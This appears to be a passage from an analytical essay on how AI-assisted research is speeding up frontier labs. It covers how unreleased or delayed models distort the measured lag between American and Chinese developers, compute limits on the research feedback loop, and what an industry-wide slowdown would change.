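The estimate surprised these forecasters from the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The result is a reason to revise the model, since its forecast probability was so low, but also to want to see the redacted evidence.

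METR thinks that factors besides AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. An earlier speed-up came with reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI links it to new training methods and longer reasoning, which did not require AI to do the research.

Anthropic also began this period behind on Epoch AI's public index, where it set no records between August 2025 and March 2026. Its speed-up therefore first helped it overtake OpenAI and Google, which eroded their lead. It has not clearly pulled away since. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on SemiAnalysis's difficult GDPx test.

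### Models that outsiders can't see

A model can speed up its developer's research before anyone else can use it. Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement. The public got something comparable three and a half months after employees did, when Claude Fable 5 came out in early June. Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, according to scaling01.

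The lag depends heavily on which of these dates it is counted from. If a Chinese model reached the level of Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, as Moonshot's trend suggested, it would be six and a half months behind the release of Fable 5, eight and a half months behind the announcement of Mythos Preview, and ten months behind the first known use of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic.

Governments can also remove models from public use. In June, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models because of security concerns, as AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reports. Investors and executives complained that the government was deciding case by case who could use frontier models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The models later returned to the market. The withdrawal hardly affected the public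 frontier on Epoch AI's index, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored within about a point of Fable 5. A withdrawal need not slow the developer if it can still use the model in-house.

AI companies use some models internally without selling them. In August, Anthropic described "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, longer tasks and producing data but which it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called the model a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though a smaller one than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. In late November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted these could be released safely. No published scores measure how far ahead those models are.

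Companies have also delayed models they intended to sell. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, it decided to release the model widely but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

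Followers hold models back too, but apparently for less time. DeepSeek was using an early R1 internally at least three weeks before its release. Chinese developers need customers and investors, which gives them a reason to release quickly, and scaling01 estimates that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the true gap. The correction is simple:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

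Here the leader's delay is how long it kept a model in-house before release, and the model in question is the older one that the follower has just matched. If the measured lag is six months, the leader's delay is six weeks and the follower's is two weeks, then the true lag is seven months. With the same measured lag, a leader's delay of three and a half months and a follower's delay of one month would make the true lag eight and a half months.

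A steady delay in the leader's releases makes the lag look too short but doesn't change its trend. If the delay grows, however, a constant lag can appear to shrink. For example, if the delay rose from one month to three, the measured lag would fall by two months without any real catching up. A model that Anthropic withholds today reduces the public score gap immediately, but it affects the backward-looking lag only when a follower reaches that model's level, perhaps in 2027.

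Withholding a model also stops rivals from distilling it. But the developer gives up revenue, which slows the loop through money and chips described in the previous section. A leader that kept its best models entirely in-house would be betting that faster research was worth more than sales.

### Limits on the loop

AI researchers can write code and propose ideas in almost any quantity, but experiments need chips. One version of this objection appears in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which describes progress in methods by the equation

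dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the methods, E is the computation spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants (this λ is unrelated to Sytsma's). The better the methods already are, the harder it is to improve them by another percent. For A to grow at a steady rate, E must keep growing, and the growth rate of A is then λ/β times that of E. The equation has no term for researchers, so adding even a million AI researchers would not change A's growth unless they made better use of the chips.

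This is an extreme assumption, chosen because it is plausible and keeps the model simple. Cotra's square root is a middle position, where more researchers help but each further increase helps less. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted. Forethought thinks the loop could go far even without extra chips. Its simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which holds computing power constant, gives about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would fit at least three years of progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit in at least ten.

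AI can also help a company run more experiments on the chips it has by writing faster kernels, the small programs that carry out basic calculations on a chip. This helps followers too, and it matters more to a developer that can't buy the best chips. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 alongside Claude Fable 5 at the frontier of writing kernels, one of the few research skills on which a Chinese model has been level with the best. Researchers at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute have built a benchmark for using AI to write kernels for Huawei's chips, which Clark, in *Import AI 482*, says helps China with "its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

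A follower six months behind can use an AI research assistant that is only six months behind the leader's. Both sides' progress then follows the same law, and the lag stays constant. The follower does even better if it can use the leader's newest public model, because it gets the faster research tool at almost the same time as the leader's customers. The leader's advantage then comes from its unreleased models and from having enough chips to run far more copies of them.

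So far the public record doesn't show the lag growing in this way. Suppose American companies' released models had begun improving twice as fast in October 2025, while those of a follower seven months behind kept improving at the old pace. The backward-looking lag would have stayed at seven months until May 2026 and then grown by half a month every month, reaching nine and a half months in October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag that month was probably six to seven and a half months.

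This is probably because the doubling had not yet reached the best public models. The American record on Epoch AI's index rose by about 16 points in the year to October 2026, from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, up from an earlier trend of 14 a year. The best Chinese score rose by about 14. Only Claude Fable 5.2, in November, was far enough above the old trend to suggest a faster pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and no other change in speed, but that the acceleration is visible when unreleased models are included. If those models or their successors are released in 2027, the gap in points should widen first, and the lag should grow several months later.

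### If the leader slows down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, which was examining the company at the time, found it moving about twice as fast as a year before. OpenAI delayed Astra's release, which is different from slowing its research. A late release shortens the measured lag, but the developer keeps its true lead as long as its research continues.

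If progress depends only on capability, a leader that works at half speed for six months makes only three months' progress, so the true lag shrinks by three months. This holds for dC/dt = C² as well as for steady progress. In the earlier example, a slowdown from month 12 to month 18 would move the leader's T from month 24 to month 27 and cut the lag from seven months to four. Feedback doesn't change the number of months lost, but each lost month means a larger difference in capability later on.

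For a single company, the nearest rival matters more than China. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 30 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company that paused alone for a month or two could lose its lead to another American developer. Lifland and colleagues therefore favor an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

If every American company paused for six months, a Chinese developer that was seven months behind and did all its own research would be one month behind when the Americans resumed, and would stay there. A developer that only copied would also come within a month of the leaders, but would then run out of new work to copy and fall back to seven months behind. Chinese developers do some of both, so they would probably keep part of that gain. How much they kept would depend on how well they could work without a leader to follow.
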